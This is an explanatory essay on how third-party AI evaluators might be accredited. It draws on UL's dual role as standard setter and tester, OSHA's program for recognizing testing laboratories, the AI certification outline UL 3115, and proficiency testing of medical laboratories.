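# Accrediting third-party AI evaluators when standard setters also sell assessments

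## Standards, testing, certification and accreditation: who does what

Third-party AI evaluation is the examination of an AI system, or of the company that develops it, by an organization that neither makes nor buys the system. An evaluator may measure what a model can do, try to make it misbehave, or audit a developer's safety procedures. Regulators, customers and insurers rely on the findings. Older industries have long bought the same kind of service for electrical goods, medical tests and company accounts, and over time they split it into separate jobs: writing requirements, testing products against them, certifying the products that pass, and confirming that the testers are competent. A public authority steps in if a dangerous product still reaches the market. In AI, it isn't settled who does several of these jobs, and some organizations do more than one, including bodies that write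 a standard and also sell assessments against it.

Specialists call the whole activity conformity assessment. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, publish the vocabulary in ISO/IEC 17000, which defines conformity assessment as showing that an object meets specified requirements (ISO, 2020). The object can be a product, process, person or organization.

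### From a written standard to a recall

The safety requirements for a toaster sold in the United States come from UL 1026, a standard for household electric cooking appliances. Its publisher, UL, is a safety organization that writes standards and also sells testing. According to UL's *Household Electric Cooking and Food Serving Appliances*, the standard requires, for example, that toaster ovens have protection against overheating and that pressure cookers withstand five times their maximum design pressure. The standard continues to change, and ANSI's *Standard for Electric Household Cooking and Food Serving Appliances* (2026) lists a revision dated June 9, 2026, much of it about electric pressure cookers.

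A laboratory then tests a sample toaster. The result applies only to that toaster, and the buyer will own a different one. *Certification of Workplace Products by Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2010), published by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, explains how certification covers the toasters that are sold. Once the sample passes, the laboratory inspects the factory to see whether production units will match it. It then issues a certificate and lets the manufacturer put the laboratory's mark on each unit. Afterward, it returns periodically to check that the toasters being made are still identical to the one it tested. OSHA requires one organization to do both the testing and the certifying, and has conceded that the name "testing laboratory" is a little misleading for that reason.

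For workplace products, OSHA itself decides whether a laboratory is fit to test and certify. It checks that the laboratory is independent of manufacturers, suppliers and vendors and can test to specific standards, and it repeats the evaluation regularly. OSHA calls this recognition, but it is the work of an accreditation body. Recognition is limited in scope. A laboratory recognized for kitchen appliances may not be recognized for forklifts, in which case its mark on a forklift, though genuine, would not count under OSHA's rules. Private accreditation matters too. Intertek, which competes with UL, tests appliances to UL's standard, and Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2022) told clients that its accreditation requires it to review their reports whenever UL revises the standard.

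Enforcement depends on where the toaster is used. A toaster in an office kitchen falls under OSHA's rule that a recognized laboratory must approve most electric equipment used at work, and an employer who ignores the rule breaks the law. A toaster at home falls under the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), whose rules are looser. According to Compliance Gate's *CPSC Product Safety Regulations and Standards*, children's products must go through a laboratory that the CPSC accepts, but products for general use need not. The CPSC does not endorse UL's standards, but its *Search for Voluntary Standards* warns that if a product fails to meet one, the agency may find a substantial hazard, which can lead to a recall. CPSC's *Panasonic Recalls Electric Toaster Ovens Due to Shock and Fire Hazards* (2026) describes a recall on July 16, 2026 of about 11,480 ovens whose power cords could have too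 little insulation. Nobody had reported a fire or an injury. Federal law bars anyone from selling the recalled ovens.

So five jobs do not mean five organizations, even for a toaster. UL writes and tests. OSHA vouches for laboratories and also enforces.

### What "third party" means, and what it leaves out

ISO classifies assessments by the assessor's interest in what is being assessed. A first-party assessment is done by the maker or provider, or by an outside consultant under its control. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest, such as a purchaser. ISO also puts consumer groups and regulators in this category because they represent users. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Practitioners use these terms more loosely. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes outside verification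 of AI, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN calls audit firms the "second party".

A laboratory that the manufacturer chose and pays is still a third party in ISO's sense. ISO also distinguishes independence, meaning freedom from another organization's control, from impartiality, meaning objectivity about the outcome. A laboratory can be independent without being impartial. For example, a laboratory that a toaster company pays but doesn't control may still want the toaster to pass.

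Three other standards set the rules for the organizations involved:

- ISO/IEC 17025 governs laboratories, and IEC (2017) applies it to any organization that does laboratory work, whatever its size.
- ISO/IEC 17065 governs bodies that certify products, processes and services; ISO (2012) set requirements there for their competence, consistency and impartiality.
- ISO/IEC 17011 governs accreditation bodies, which ISO (2017) described as independent both of the assessors they accredit and of those assessors' clients. (Other accreditation bodies check them in turn, through peer evaluation.)

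Accreditation in this sense is a finding about competence and impartiality for a stated kind of work. Registration only puts a name on an official list, and what it proves depends on what the registrar checks first. A license is a government's permission to do something, normally something that is unlawful without it. AI legislation uses these terms and others, not always in their usual sense. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys the American measures. California's SB 813, which passed in September 2026, lets a state agency "designate" independent verification organizations (IVOs) that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, which is close to accreditation. A companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029, and a buyer who reads "state-registered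 AI auditor" on a website could easily take it for a judgment of competence. Ohio's HB 628 would create a voluntary license, which would also work more like accreditation. The federal FRONTIER AI Act, a bill from July 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo assessment every six months by IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department, so only license holders could do the required work.

### The same jobs for an AI model

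Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and co-wrote the IVO paper, told Fathom that no clean benchmark exists for an AI agent that an insurer uses to handle customers who contest a decision. Without an equivalent of the toaster's UL 1026, the evaluator and the client write the criteria together, and she says she helps clients define "good" in every one of her engagements. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reports that most of the experts interviewed about current practice pointed to internal, proprietary frameworks. Standards for evaluators have begun to appear. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes AEF-1 as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation and cites its rules on independence and on disclosing conflicts of interest. Those rules cover the evaluator's conduct and don't settle how safe the insurer's agent has to be.

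Many organizations test AI, but they depend on developers for access. A laboratory can buy a toaster in a shop and test it, but an AI evaluator often needs logs, internal data or deeper access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form. Researchers who probe models uninvited risk losing access or facing legal threats. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with employee-like privileges. That widens access a good deal, but Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings have already begun.

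Almost no one certifies AI systems yet. The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation studied fields from aerospace to medical devices and reported in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) that certification was consistently among the last pieces to mature, after standards and assessment methods. AI is also harder to certify than mass-produced goods. With factory inspections, one test can cover a million toasters because the toasters are the same. Copies of a model are the same too, but the system around them varies, so behavior changes with the version, the settings, the connected tools and the people using it. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want each finding to apply only to a stated version, use and setting, with a new review after an update. A certificate on those terms would cover less than a UL mark does and become outdated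 sooner.

There is demand for accreditation but not yet much supply. Shea Brown, who heads the audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that he would build an accreditation system before anything else, because clients cannot tell which evaluators can do the work. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, observed that AI audits would need criteria for the audit and separate criteria for the auditor. California's designations will supply some of the criteria for auditors. Only some laws require developers to use evaluators. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028, whereas SB 813 creates a class of approved evaluators but does not require developers to hire one. Recognition of a testing laboratory matters for workplace toasters because the law requires that they be approved.

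### Payment, advice and personal ties

Whoever fills these roles will have their own interests, and the most common conflict is that the client pays them. The standard for management-system certifiers recognizes clients' fees as a threat to impartiality. Guidance from Accredia (2020), Italy's accreditation body, builds on that clause and suggests closer surveillance of certifiers that depend on one or a few clients, since losing any of them would do more damage. By that measure, the risk is high in frontier AI, where evaluators have only a small group of developers to sell to. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers, objects that under the main IVO proposals the developer would typically select the organization that certifies it as well as pay for it. AEF-1 requires disclosure where an evaluator depends financially on a developer, which informs readers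 of the pressure but does not remove it.

An assessor that also gives advice ends up assessing its own work. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Considerations for Procurement of Consultancy Services and Conformity Assessment Services* notes that consultants who have trained and advised a company would find it difficult to refuse it a certificate. Standards Malaysia's *Relationship between Certification Bodies and Consultancy* (2020) sets out the international rules. A product certifier may not design, make, install, distribute or maintain what it certifies, and may not offer consultancy. People who have advised a client on its management system may not take part in that client's certification for two years. An auditor may point out where something could improve but may not recommend a specific solution. AI evaluators who look for ways to break a model will constantly face this restriction,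 because they may report that a safety filter fails on a certain kind of request, but helping to redesign the filter would be consultancy.

Staff and funding can also create ties between assessors and the companies they assess. Standards Malaysia bars anyone involved in a certification from having commercial or other links with the client that might affect their judgment, or appear to. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends public registers of conflicts and cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. AVERI, a nonprofit that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched to promote frontier AI audits, shows how hard it is to avoid such ties. Its first $7.5 million included money from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The donors may well want tougher scrutiny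 of their employers, as Brundage says. He also writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute is not really trying to be the auditor, so the tie matters less than it would at a body that issues verdicts.

### When the standard setter sells the assessment

A laboratory that wants to please a client normally has to misapply the standard, and an accreditation body can catch this by comparing the test file with the standard's text. If the laboratory owns the standard, it can change the text instead. It can then follow the revised standard faithfully, and the accreditor will find nothing wrong.

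A standard's owner can write requirements that suit its own tests. For instance, it can prescribe a method for which only its own laboratory has the equipment or, in AI, a set of test questions that only it holds. ISO and the IEC forbid something close to this in their own documents. Under ISO's neutrality principle, a standard may not prefer one type of assessment over another, and a manufacturer, a purchaser and an independent body must all be able to apply it. The principle binds committees writing ISO and IEC standards, but a private company publishing an AI benchmark is free to ignore it. OSHA partly addresses the problem by accepting only test standards developed through a consensus process, in which others besides the owner have a say.

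A standard's owner can limit who else may assess against it. Most directly, it can let only its own staff award the mark. Less directly, it could charge rivals heavily for training or show revisions to its own laboratory early. For toasters, OSHA has largely blocked the direct method, because any laboratory with the right recognition can certify to UL's standard. UL still has some advantage. Interference Technology, a trade publication, counted 17 recognized laboratories and remarked that many people still wrongly believe UL is the only source of approvals, because so many of the standards carry its name.

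A standard setter that earns revenue from each certificate can attract more customers by loosening its standard so that more products pass, and the temptation grows when a rival offers an easier one. But if its mark sells because buyers trust it, the standard setter has a reason to keep the standard demanding. Which motive is stronger probably depends on whether buyers can tell a strict mark from a lax one, and at present buyers of AI evaluations mostly cannot.

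Finally, the owner can be slow to repair a standard that it knows to be weak. A revision makes laboratories review old reports, costs clients money and implies that certified products were less safe than the mark suggested. UL 1026 shows how long a repair can take, though not why. Intertek's *Standard Update for UL 1026* lists new toaster requirements in a revision of January 2016. Most of that revision was to take effect on September 19, 2017, but an amended notice from Intertek exempted toasters and toaster ovens from that deadline without setting a new one. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2018) gives the next deadline on record, November 24, 2020, which probably covered the postponed toaster rules. If so, those rules took effect nearly five years after the revision. Manufacturers may simply have needed time to redesign their products, and a standard setter that sold no assessments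 might have given them just as long.

International rules are strict about consultancy but do not stop an organization from both setting standards and certifying against them. ISO/IEC 17065 states that a scheme owner, the body that controls a certification program, can also be the certifier, and that the standard is "not intended to restrict the role or choice of scheme owners". It does require a mechanism for safeguarding impartiality, but Abdullah (2026), in *ISO/IEC 17065*, explains that this mechanism gives input on certification activities. It does not cover writing the standard. Practice varies. ISO's *Conformity assessment* says that ISO does no certification and refers readers elsewhere. The British standards body BSI sells standards and, in its *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories*, also calls itself the number one certification body in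 the UK and US. Its safeguard, according to its *Certification Business Policy*, is a set of independent impartiality committees.

### Reasons to combine the roles anyway

Testing laboratories are likely to meet new faults and features before a standards committee hears of them. UL 1026, for example, has had to take in touch controls and appliances that a phone can operate. In AI, testing and standard writing are even more closely linked. When one of Chowdhury's automotive clients worried that an AI system might distract drivers, no test for that existed, so her company had to invent one and developed the criterion as it tested. Supporters of IVOs make the point more generally. AI Frontiers, though critical of the model, reports their view that private verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency and that competition will keep their standards current. The argument shows that standard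 writers need testers' knowledge, which they could get from laboratories that publish the failures they find or send staff to an independent committee. In AI, though, developers often control what an evaluator may publish, so this knowledge spreads less freely than it would from an appliance laboratory.

Standards also cost a lot of money to draft and revise, and American regulators rely on others to do this work. OSHA leaves product requirements to outside standards organizations. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the law requires the CPSC to rely on a voluntary standard whenever that standard adequately addresses the hazard and industry is likely to comply. If assessment fees did not fund this work, the money would have to come from elsewhere, and the alternatives have their own faults. Selling copies puts safety standards behind a paywall, and membership dues give regulated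 companies leverage over the budget. It is unclear how many standards would go unwritten without assessment fees, but some probably would, especially in a field with as few shared standards as AI.

A new field may also have hardly anyone else qualified to do the assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that excluding every expert with a conflict of interest could leave too few qualified auditors, but that including them without safeguards creates obvious conflicts. Chowdhury thinks it is "nearly impossible" at present to be a purely independent evaluator. This shortage is a strong reason to tolerate combined roles now, but it weakens as more organizations learn to do the work, so it does little to justify making those roles permanent. A regulator that allows combined roles for this reason could let the permission expire once enough other evaluators qualify.

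## Underwriters Laboratories: a standard setter that sells testing

UL began as a laboratory for fire insurers. By 1893 a run of city fires had nearly ruined the American fire insurance industry, and The Hustle's *The tiny logos behind a global power shift* quotes the president of the National Board of Fire Underwriters warning colleagues that it would take "only one more disaster". Electricity was new in most buildings, and insurers didn't know which wires and fittings would start a fire. William Henry Merrill, who worked for the insurers (at the Board of Fire Insurance Underwriters, according to Marketplace (2016)), set out to test them. He used the insurers' money to open the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which became UL. UL Standards & Engagement, the nonprofit that now writes UL's standards, dates the first test, on noncombustible insulation, to March 24, 1894. The first standard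 covered tin-clad fire doors and is still in print in its 21st edition.

The insurers had good reason to want accurate results. If the laboratory passed bad wiring and a warehouse burned down, the insurers that sponsored it paid for the warehouse. Excessive strictness hurt them too, since an insurer that rejected sound equipment would lose customers to one that accepted it. The incentive was incomplete, because insurers can recover steady losses by raising premiums and a fire also hurts people whom no policy covers. Still, the insurers had an interest in how the equipment performed in use, which pushed them toward caution and puts them closer to a second party than a third in ISO's terms.

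Manufacturers now pay for the testing, which UL Solutions carries out. The company had more than 80,000 customers in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. If it passes a bad product, it risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, but it doesn't routinely pay for the resulting damage.

### The rivals' challenge

For years, federal rules steered business to UL by name. OSHA had based its fire and electrical requirements on private codes that relied on independent testing, and 23 of its provisions named UL, Factory Mutual Research Corporation (a laboratory that also had insurance ties) or both. According to OSHA's final rule in the Federal Register (1988), 13 of these provisions allowed only those two laboratories. A truck transporting explosives, for example, could carry only fire extinguishers that UL or Factory Mutual had listed or approved. A trucking company that relied on another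 laboratory's approval would have broken the rule, even if that laboratory had tested the extinguisher just as well.

OSHA found that UL had also written most of the test standards used for this equipment. Those standards had gone through the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which designates a standard as national after its developer has followed a consensus process. So a rival had to test against UL's standards and then persuade customers to accept a mark not named in the government's rules.

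MET Electrical Testing Company, a laboratory in Baltimore, sued the Secretary of Labor. In a 1983 settlement, OSHA agreed to keep working on a rule that would delete the two names and create a workable way to approve other laboratories. The agency already had an accreditation procedure from 1973 but had never put it into effect. OSHA proposed a new rule in 1984 and held hearings, but several years passed without a final version. MET sued again, and in December 1987 a judge gave the agency 120 days to finish the rule.

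At the hearings, only a contractors' association objected to changing the old arrangement, arguing that the public relied on familiar labels and could find a change confusing. UL's representative told OSHA, "We don't want to be singled out, named." Factory Mutual agreed that other laboratories could do the work. UL's lack of resistance is easier to understand given that its standards stayed in use, its mark stayed familiar, and the new rule recognized it from the start for five years. UL had to apply for renewal only when that period ended in 1993 (Federal Register, 1995).

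In 1984, OSHA proposed designating the standards that laboratories test against. Many commenters called this impractical, and OSHA decided that it could disrupt working systems. The 1988 rule therefore opened up testing but did not change who wrote the standards.

### How OSHA recognizes a laboratory

A laboratory that passes OSHA's review becomes a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory. eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* sets out the current procedure. An applicant states which equipment it wants to test and how, and must prove that it qualifies. OSHA's reviewers visit its facilities where necessary and give it a written report. If they find against it, the applicant gets one chance to revise the application or to argue its case to the Assistant Secretary of Labor, who runs the agency. OSHA then publishes a preliminary finding, opens the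 file for inspection and allows at least 30 days for public comment, so a competitor can object. A successful applicant receives a letter, valid for five years, that lists what it may test and under what conditions.

The scope of a laboratory's recognition can be very narrow. Intertek's *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020) explains that OSHA defines it by test standard, laboratory site and any supplemental programs, such as those for using outside work. OSHA wrote in 1988 that a laboratory could be recognized for safety cans alone. Narrow recognition made it easier for rivals to enter, because they could compete with UL on one product without matching its whole range. The Federal Register (1995) repeats OSHA's position that a recognized laboratory may also subcontract some tests, provided the laboratory that does the work is capable of it.

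OSHA requires a laboratory to be "completely independent" of the manufacturers and vendors whose equipment it tests and of the employers who must use approved equipment, but the agency applies this rule less strictly than it is written. When the laboratory Curtis-Straus applied for renewal, OSHA reviewed its ownership and preliminarily found that it failed the requirement. OSHA's *Curtis-Straus LLC* explains that, under the agency's policy, even a laboratory exposed to commercial or financial pressure may be able to keep its recognition. The requirement also does not cover two of the conflicts described earlier, so a laboratory can depend on its clients' fees for income and can test against a standard that it wrote.

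OSHA audits laboratories after recognizing them. An earlier edition of OSHA's directive for the program provided for on-site, office and unscheduled audits. The laboratories make follow-up visits to factories, and a 2019 directive requires them to arrive without warning the manufacturer, according to FM Approvals' *OSHA mandates unannounced audits* (2020). They also check in the field that manufacturers are using their marks properly. Laboratories pay OSHA for its reviews and audits, but the fee covers only the cost of staff time and travel, so OSHA does not profit from approving a laboratory.

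OSHA can also revoke a laboratory's recognition. It must first give the laboratory a chance to fix the problem, and if the laboratory asks for a hearing, OSHA has to prove its case before an administrative law judge. Any interested person can supply the information that starts the process, and rivals are well placed to do so. ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008) reported that Applied Research Laboratories had lost its recognition.

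### Certifying to a competitor's standard

A laboratory that wants to certify office toasters to UL 1026 doesn't need UL's permission at any stage. It names the standard in its application to OSHA, which checks whether it has the equipment, staff and procedures for the tests. The standard must also provide adequate safety, keep up with national codes and come from a process open to industry, users, consumers and government, unless ANSI or ASTM, another standards organization, has designated it. Once recognized, the laboratory tests the toasters and applies its own mark, which employers can rely on just as they could on UL's.

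The program also gives OSHA some control when a laboratory revises a test standard it owns. The laboratory must notify the agency, certify that the new version is at least as effective and supply supporting data. If OSHA concludes that the revision isn't "substantially equivalent" in safety, it stops recognizing the laboratory for that work. However, a laboratory doesn't have to report adopting a standards organization's revision of an ANSI-designated standard. So for most UL standards, the consensus process is the main protection against a loosened requirement, although OSHA kept the right to reject an ANSI standard that would make workers less safe. When a standards organization withdraws a standard, OSHA updates the laboratories' recognitions to match.

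By 2020, Intertek counted 19 recognized laboratories. Manufacturers therefore have a choice, though the count doesn't show how the laboratories divide the market, and UL has advantages besides its familiar name. A toaster's cord, thermostat and switches may each have their own certification. If a laboratory refuses to accept another's certification of those parts, the manufacturer may have to pay for the same test twice. In its annual report, UL Solutions lists as a business risk any requirement that it accept other parties' test results or component certifications. The company presumably has some freedom to refuse them now and benefits from it.

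### Who owns UL, and where the money goes

UL now consists of three organizations. UL Research Institutes, a charity whose legal name is still Underwriters Laboratories Inc., does safety research. It is the sole member of UL Standards & Engagement, roughly the nonprofit equivalent of a sole owner. UL Standards & Engagement writes the standards and is the controlling shareholder of UL Solutions, the company that sells testing, certification, software and advice. UL Solutions owns the UL Mark.

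UL Solutions listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. The standards nonprofit sold the shares. The group's accounts, in Underwriters Laboratories' *Reports on Federal Awards in Accordance with the Uniform Guidance*, record sales of 38.87 million shares at $28 that April, 23 million at $49 in September 2024 and 14.375 million at $78 in December 2025. The nonprofit received about $3.2 billion from these sales after costs, and it still holds about 62% of the company's stock and a majority of the votes.

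The split did put the people who draft a toaster standard and the people who sell toaster tests in different organizations. The testing company, UL Solutions, can't give orders to the nonprofit that sets the standards, but the nonprofit has control over UL Solutions. UL Solutions warns investors about the nonprofit's "significant influence" over it, including special rights under a stockholder agreement. Investors may fear that the nonprofit will put safety ahead of profit, though consumers would probably welcome that.

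The nonprofit that writes UL's standards and the company that sells testing remain financially close. UL Solutions (2026) reported revenue of $3,053 million for 2025, and the whole group's operating revenue was $3,080 million, so testing and its related services brought in about 99% of it. At the December sale price, the nonprofit's remaining shares in the company were worth about $9.7 billion, more than the $6.55 billion in investments on the group's balance sheet. The organizations also have personal ties. The board's letter to shareholders in UL Solutions' 2026 proxy statement describes its writer's years of close collaboration with all three.

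UL Solutions tells investors that it would lose business if regulators or industry required fewer inspections, tests or certifications, and its largest shareholder writes many of those requirements. Nothing in the accounts suggests that UL has ever added unnecessary tests to a standard to sell more testing, and rivals would object to a requirement that only UL's laboratories could meet. But they would have little reason to object to an unnecessary test that every laboratory could run, because it would bring them work too. Manufacturers would have to resist it, with help from the other members of the standards committee.

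UL's split has separated the organizations much more than it has separated their financial interests. Each planned sale of shares gives the nonprofit a reason to want a high share price. This conflict should shrink as the nonprofit sells more shares and invests the proceeds elsewhere.

### UL 3115 and the AI certificate

UL Solutions, the company that sells the certificates, also wrote UL 3115, UL's safety document for products that contain AI. A separate nonprofit writes UL's standards, but UL 3115 is an "Outline of Investigation", which is what UL Solutions calls safety criteria that it develops itself when a new technology has no established UL Standard. UL Solutions (2025) announced on November 4, 2025, four days after the document came out, that it would certify products against it.

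The company says the content aligns with work by ISO, the IEC and the engineering body IEEE, and refers to European AI and privacy law. Its public account of the document doesn't mention a consensus committee or a period for public comment. Robert Slone, the company's chief scientist, argues in UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026) that an outline has the advantage of being quick to update. That's a fair point, since a committee could take longer to draft a standard than a model stays on the market. But the format also lets UL Solutions change the requirements quickly without anyone else's agreement. Slone expects that something like UL 3115 may eventually become a UL Standard, which would presumably give outsiders more say.

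UL 3115 is meant for use alongside a product's ordinary standard. UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* gives examples ranging from circuit breakers with AI safety functions to customer service applications built on large language models. The assessment covers technical matters such as robustness and risk management, ethical matters such as bias and privacy, and governance, including how the developer collects data and manages the product over its life. UL Solutions first agrees with the customer on the product's intended use and the requirements that apply. It then examines the user interface, including any way for a person to override the system, and the customer's quality and risk management. Finally, it reviews evidence about design and testing, including cybersecurity, and decides whether to certify the product.

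Slone said in May 2026 that UL Solutions was delivering the service entirely through document review and that "physical testing is not taking place". Customers submit documents showing how they built their systems. In the same interview, he described evidence-based evaluation as testing how a system responds under different conditions. The two statements can both be true if the customer runs the tests and UL Solutions reviews the results, but then the tests are first-party work. A careful reviewer can notice that a developer never considered an obvious hazard or tested too few cases, but it is much harder to notice a failure that the developer left out of the documents.

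UL Solutions issued the first certificates in March 2026, to Qcells for an energy management system and to Omniconn for Platform 4.0, which runs smart buildings. It announced that its assessments had "confirmed" the robustness and reliability of both companies' autonomous AI systems. "Confirmed" is a strong word if, as seems likely, the reviewers again worked from documents. In *Fortune*, Brady (2026) introduced the new certification by recalling that UL's mark on tree lights and toaster cords has meant "This won't kill you" for over a century. Slone promises much less. He says a certificate means that one version of a product met defined requirements for one use at one point in time, and that it doesn't make the product free of risk. Someone who sees the familiar mark on a building control system is more likely to assume it means what Brady describes.

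UL Solutions sells both help with AI and assessments of it. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* offers training, advice, UL 3115 assessments and checks of marketing claims together, and the description of the UL 3115 process lists "remediation support" in its last stage. Whether that support stays within the international limits on consultancy depends on what the staff do. The company says that it has processes to manage conflicts of interest. It also states that it can't provide consultancy to customers for whom it acts as an official assessor of medical devices, but its descriptions of the AI service mention no such ban.

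UL Solutions neither invites nor rules out certification to UL 3115 by other companies, such as Intertek, in what it has published about the service. A product can earn the UL Mark under an outline only if UL Solutions assesses it, so a rival would have to offer its own mark. OSHA's program would give the rival little help, because it covers only equipment that workplace rules require a recognized laboratory to approve, and a document that one company wrote for itself doesn't obviously meet the program's requirement for broad outside input. A laboratory could ask OSHA to accept UL 3115 as an alternative standard for equipment such as a circuit breaker, but not for a customer service chatbot.

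### What supported UL's mark, and what AI has

UL's mark earned trust even though UL both wrote the standards and sold the tests, so combining those roles doesn't necessarily ruin a safety mark. But that trust also depended on other conditions, most of which are weak or missing in AI.

UL 3115 lacks the insurers' exposure, because no insurer backs the certificate and pays when a certified system fails. Some companies, though, have begun to sell insurance together with their own AI standard. UL Solutions does risk its valuable name. Its annual report lists brand damage first among its risks, and an AI scandal could hurt sales of certificates for ordinary appliances. This is probably the best reason to take a UL certificate for AI more seriously than one from a startup with no reputation to lose. But UL's reputation suffers only if people notice a failure and connect it to the certificate,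 which is easier after a kitchen fire than when an AI system quietly treats some customers worse than others.

Government recognition is also mostly absent. OSHA recognizes UL Solutions as a tester of workplace equipment, but that recognition doesn't cover judging whether a chatbot is fair. Private accreditation might fill part of the gap. Quality Magazine reported that ANAB, an American accreditation body, had accredited UL Solutions under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers. But the announcement doesn't mention AI or UL 3115, and even if an accreditation covered UL 3115, UL Solutions would still decide the document's content.

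Competition among AI assessors would help, but so far customers can shop around for easier requirements where each assessor uses its own document. A customer who dislikes UL's price for testing a toaster can take the same requirements to another laboratory. Common requirements for AI would likewise shift competition toward price, speed and service, and would let a regulator compare how strictly different assessors applied the same text. UL Solutions could help by turning UL 3115 over to an open committee and letting competent rivals certify against the result, much as they do with UL 1026. It would lose some sales, but it would learn whether others interpret its requirements the same way.

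Follow-up visits to factories may have an equivalent in software. Slone stresses surveillance and recertification because AI systems change. In some ways, software should be easier to monitor than a factory, since an assessor with the right access could remotely check every day which version is running and rerun its tests after each update. Reviewing documents that the customer chooses to send is much weaker than that, and weaker than an unannounced visit. OSHA's explanation of its 1988 rule gives another reason to examine products in use, which is that a laboratory testing against a standard it developed itself may well need to find out in the field whether the standard works. This applies directly to UL 3115, which is too new for anyone to have checked it against years of accidents.

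Repeatable tests may be the hardest of the five to reproduce for AI. Marketplace described a room at UL where testers burn roof shingles all day. Another laboratory can burn the same kind of shingle in the same way, and if the results differ, one of the laboratories has a problem to explain. But two reviewers reading the same file on an AI product have to judge whether its risk management is adequate, and they could disagree without either making an identifiable mistake. The only way to find out how often that happens is to give several reviewers the same file and compare their answers.

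## Proficiency testing: from medical laboratories to AI evaluators

Medical laboratories in the United States undergo proficiency testing several times a year. An outside program sends them samples without the answers, the laboratories analyze the samples, and the program scores their results. This tests whether a laboratory's results are right, which an inspector can't confirm just by seeing good equipment and trained staff. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) require the testing, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, enforces them.

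### Five samples, three times a year

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty* requires a bacteriology program, for example, to send at least five samples per round and hold at least three rounds a year. The Code's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty* sets the pass mark at 80% for most tests, so a laboratory can get one sample in five wrong. The mark is 100% for blood typing and for matching donor blood to a patient, presumably because one mistake there can kill someone. A laboratory that skips a round scores zero, with a narrow exception for one that had stopped testing patients at the time.

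Many medical tests produce a number, so regulators also have to decide how far off a result may be. When CMS revised those limits, the testing programs first simulated candidate limits using real proficiency-testing data, as the Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022) explains.

A laboratory that fails a round must train its staff, correct the problem and keep a record of the correction for two years. If it fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, its performance counts as "unsuccessful", and CMS can suspend or limit its certificate or stop its Medicare payments for that kind of test. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories*, a suspension lasts at least six months. The Code's *Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories Performing Nonwaived Testing*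 requires the laboratory to perform satisfactorily in two consecutive rounds before it can return.

With only five samples per round, the scheme is slow to catch mediocre laboratories, though it catches terrible ones quickly. Suppose a laboratory gets one sample in five wrong on average, and its errors are independent. It would still pass about 74% of rounds and would have only about a 17% chance of failing at least two of a year's three rounds. A laboratory that got half its samples wrong would have about a 90% chance of failing that often. The scheme also doesn't cover every test. The State of Tennessee's *Proficiency Testing (PT)* explains that laboratories must check the accuracy of tests missing from the federal list twice a year by some other means, and that "waived" tests need no proficiency testing.

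### The ban on asking another laboratory

A laboratory could cheat by sending its proficiency sample to another laboratory that is better at the test. The statute, as reproduced by the CDC (2013), requires a laboratory to treat proficiency samples like patients' samples, but never allows it to refer proficiency samples to another laboratory. If a laboratory routinely sends certain patient samples elsewhere for further testing, an employee can easily break the law by accident by doing the same with a proficiency sample.

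Intentionally referring proficiency testing samples to another laboratory used to automatically cost a laboratory its certificate and bar its owner from the business for two years, according to Hall Render's *CMS Publishes Final Rule on Enforcement Actions for CLIA Proficiency Testing Referral* (2014). The Congressional Record (2012) describes hospitals and laboratories that had referred samples by accident, through employees' mistakes or automated systems, and notes that CMS could not take their good faith into account. Congress then gave CMS discretion, and since 2014 there have been three levels of sanction. CAP Today reports that the harshest level covers repeat offenders and laboratories that pass off another laboratory's results as their own. They lose the certificate for a year, and their owners face a ban of at least a year and possible fines. Neither the statute nor the regulations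 define "intentional", so an HHS decision relied on the ordinary meaning, deliberate rather than accidental.

An organizer of tests for AI evaluators would need a similar ban, and would do well to copy the later version, because evaluators share code, benchmarks and sometimes staff, so innocent contact between them is likely.

### Does it make laboratories more accurate?

Proficiency tests seem to identify weak laboratories. *CAP/ACMG proficiency testing for biochemical genetics laboratories* analyzed results from 2004 to 2014, focusing on 150 laboratories that test for inherited disorders of metabolism. Depending on the test, the laboratories detected 88.2% to 93.4% of the abnormal findings and identified the disorder in 82.4% to 91.0% of cases. A minority of the laboratories made most of the errors, so a regulator who found and corrected that minority would eliminate most of the errors.

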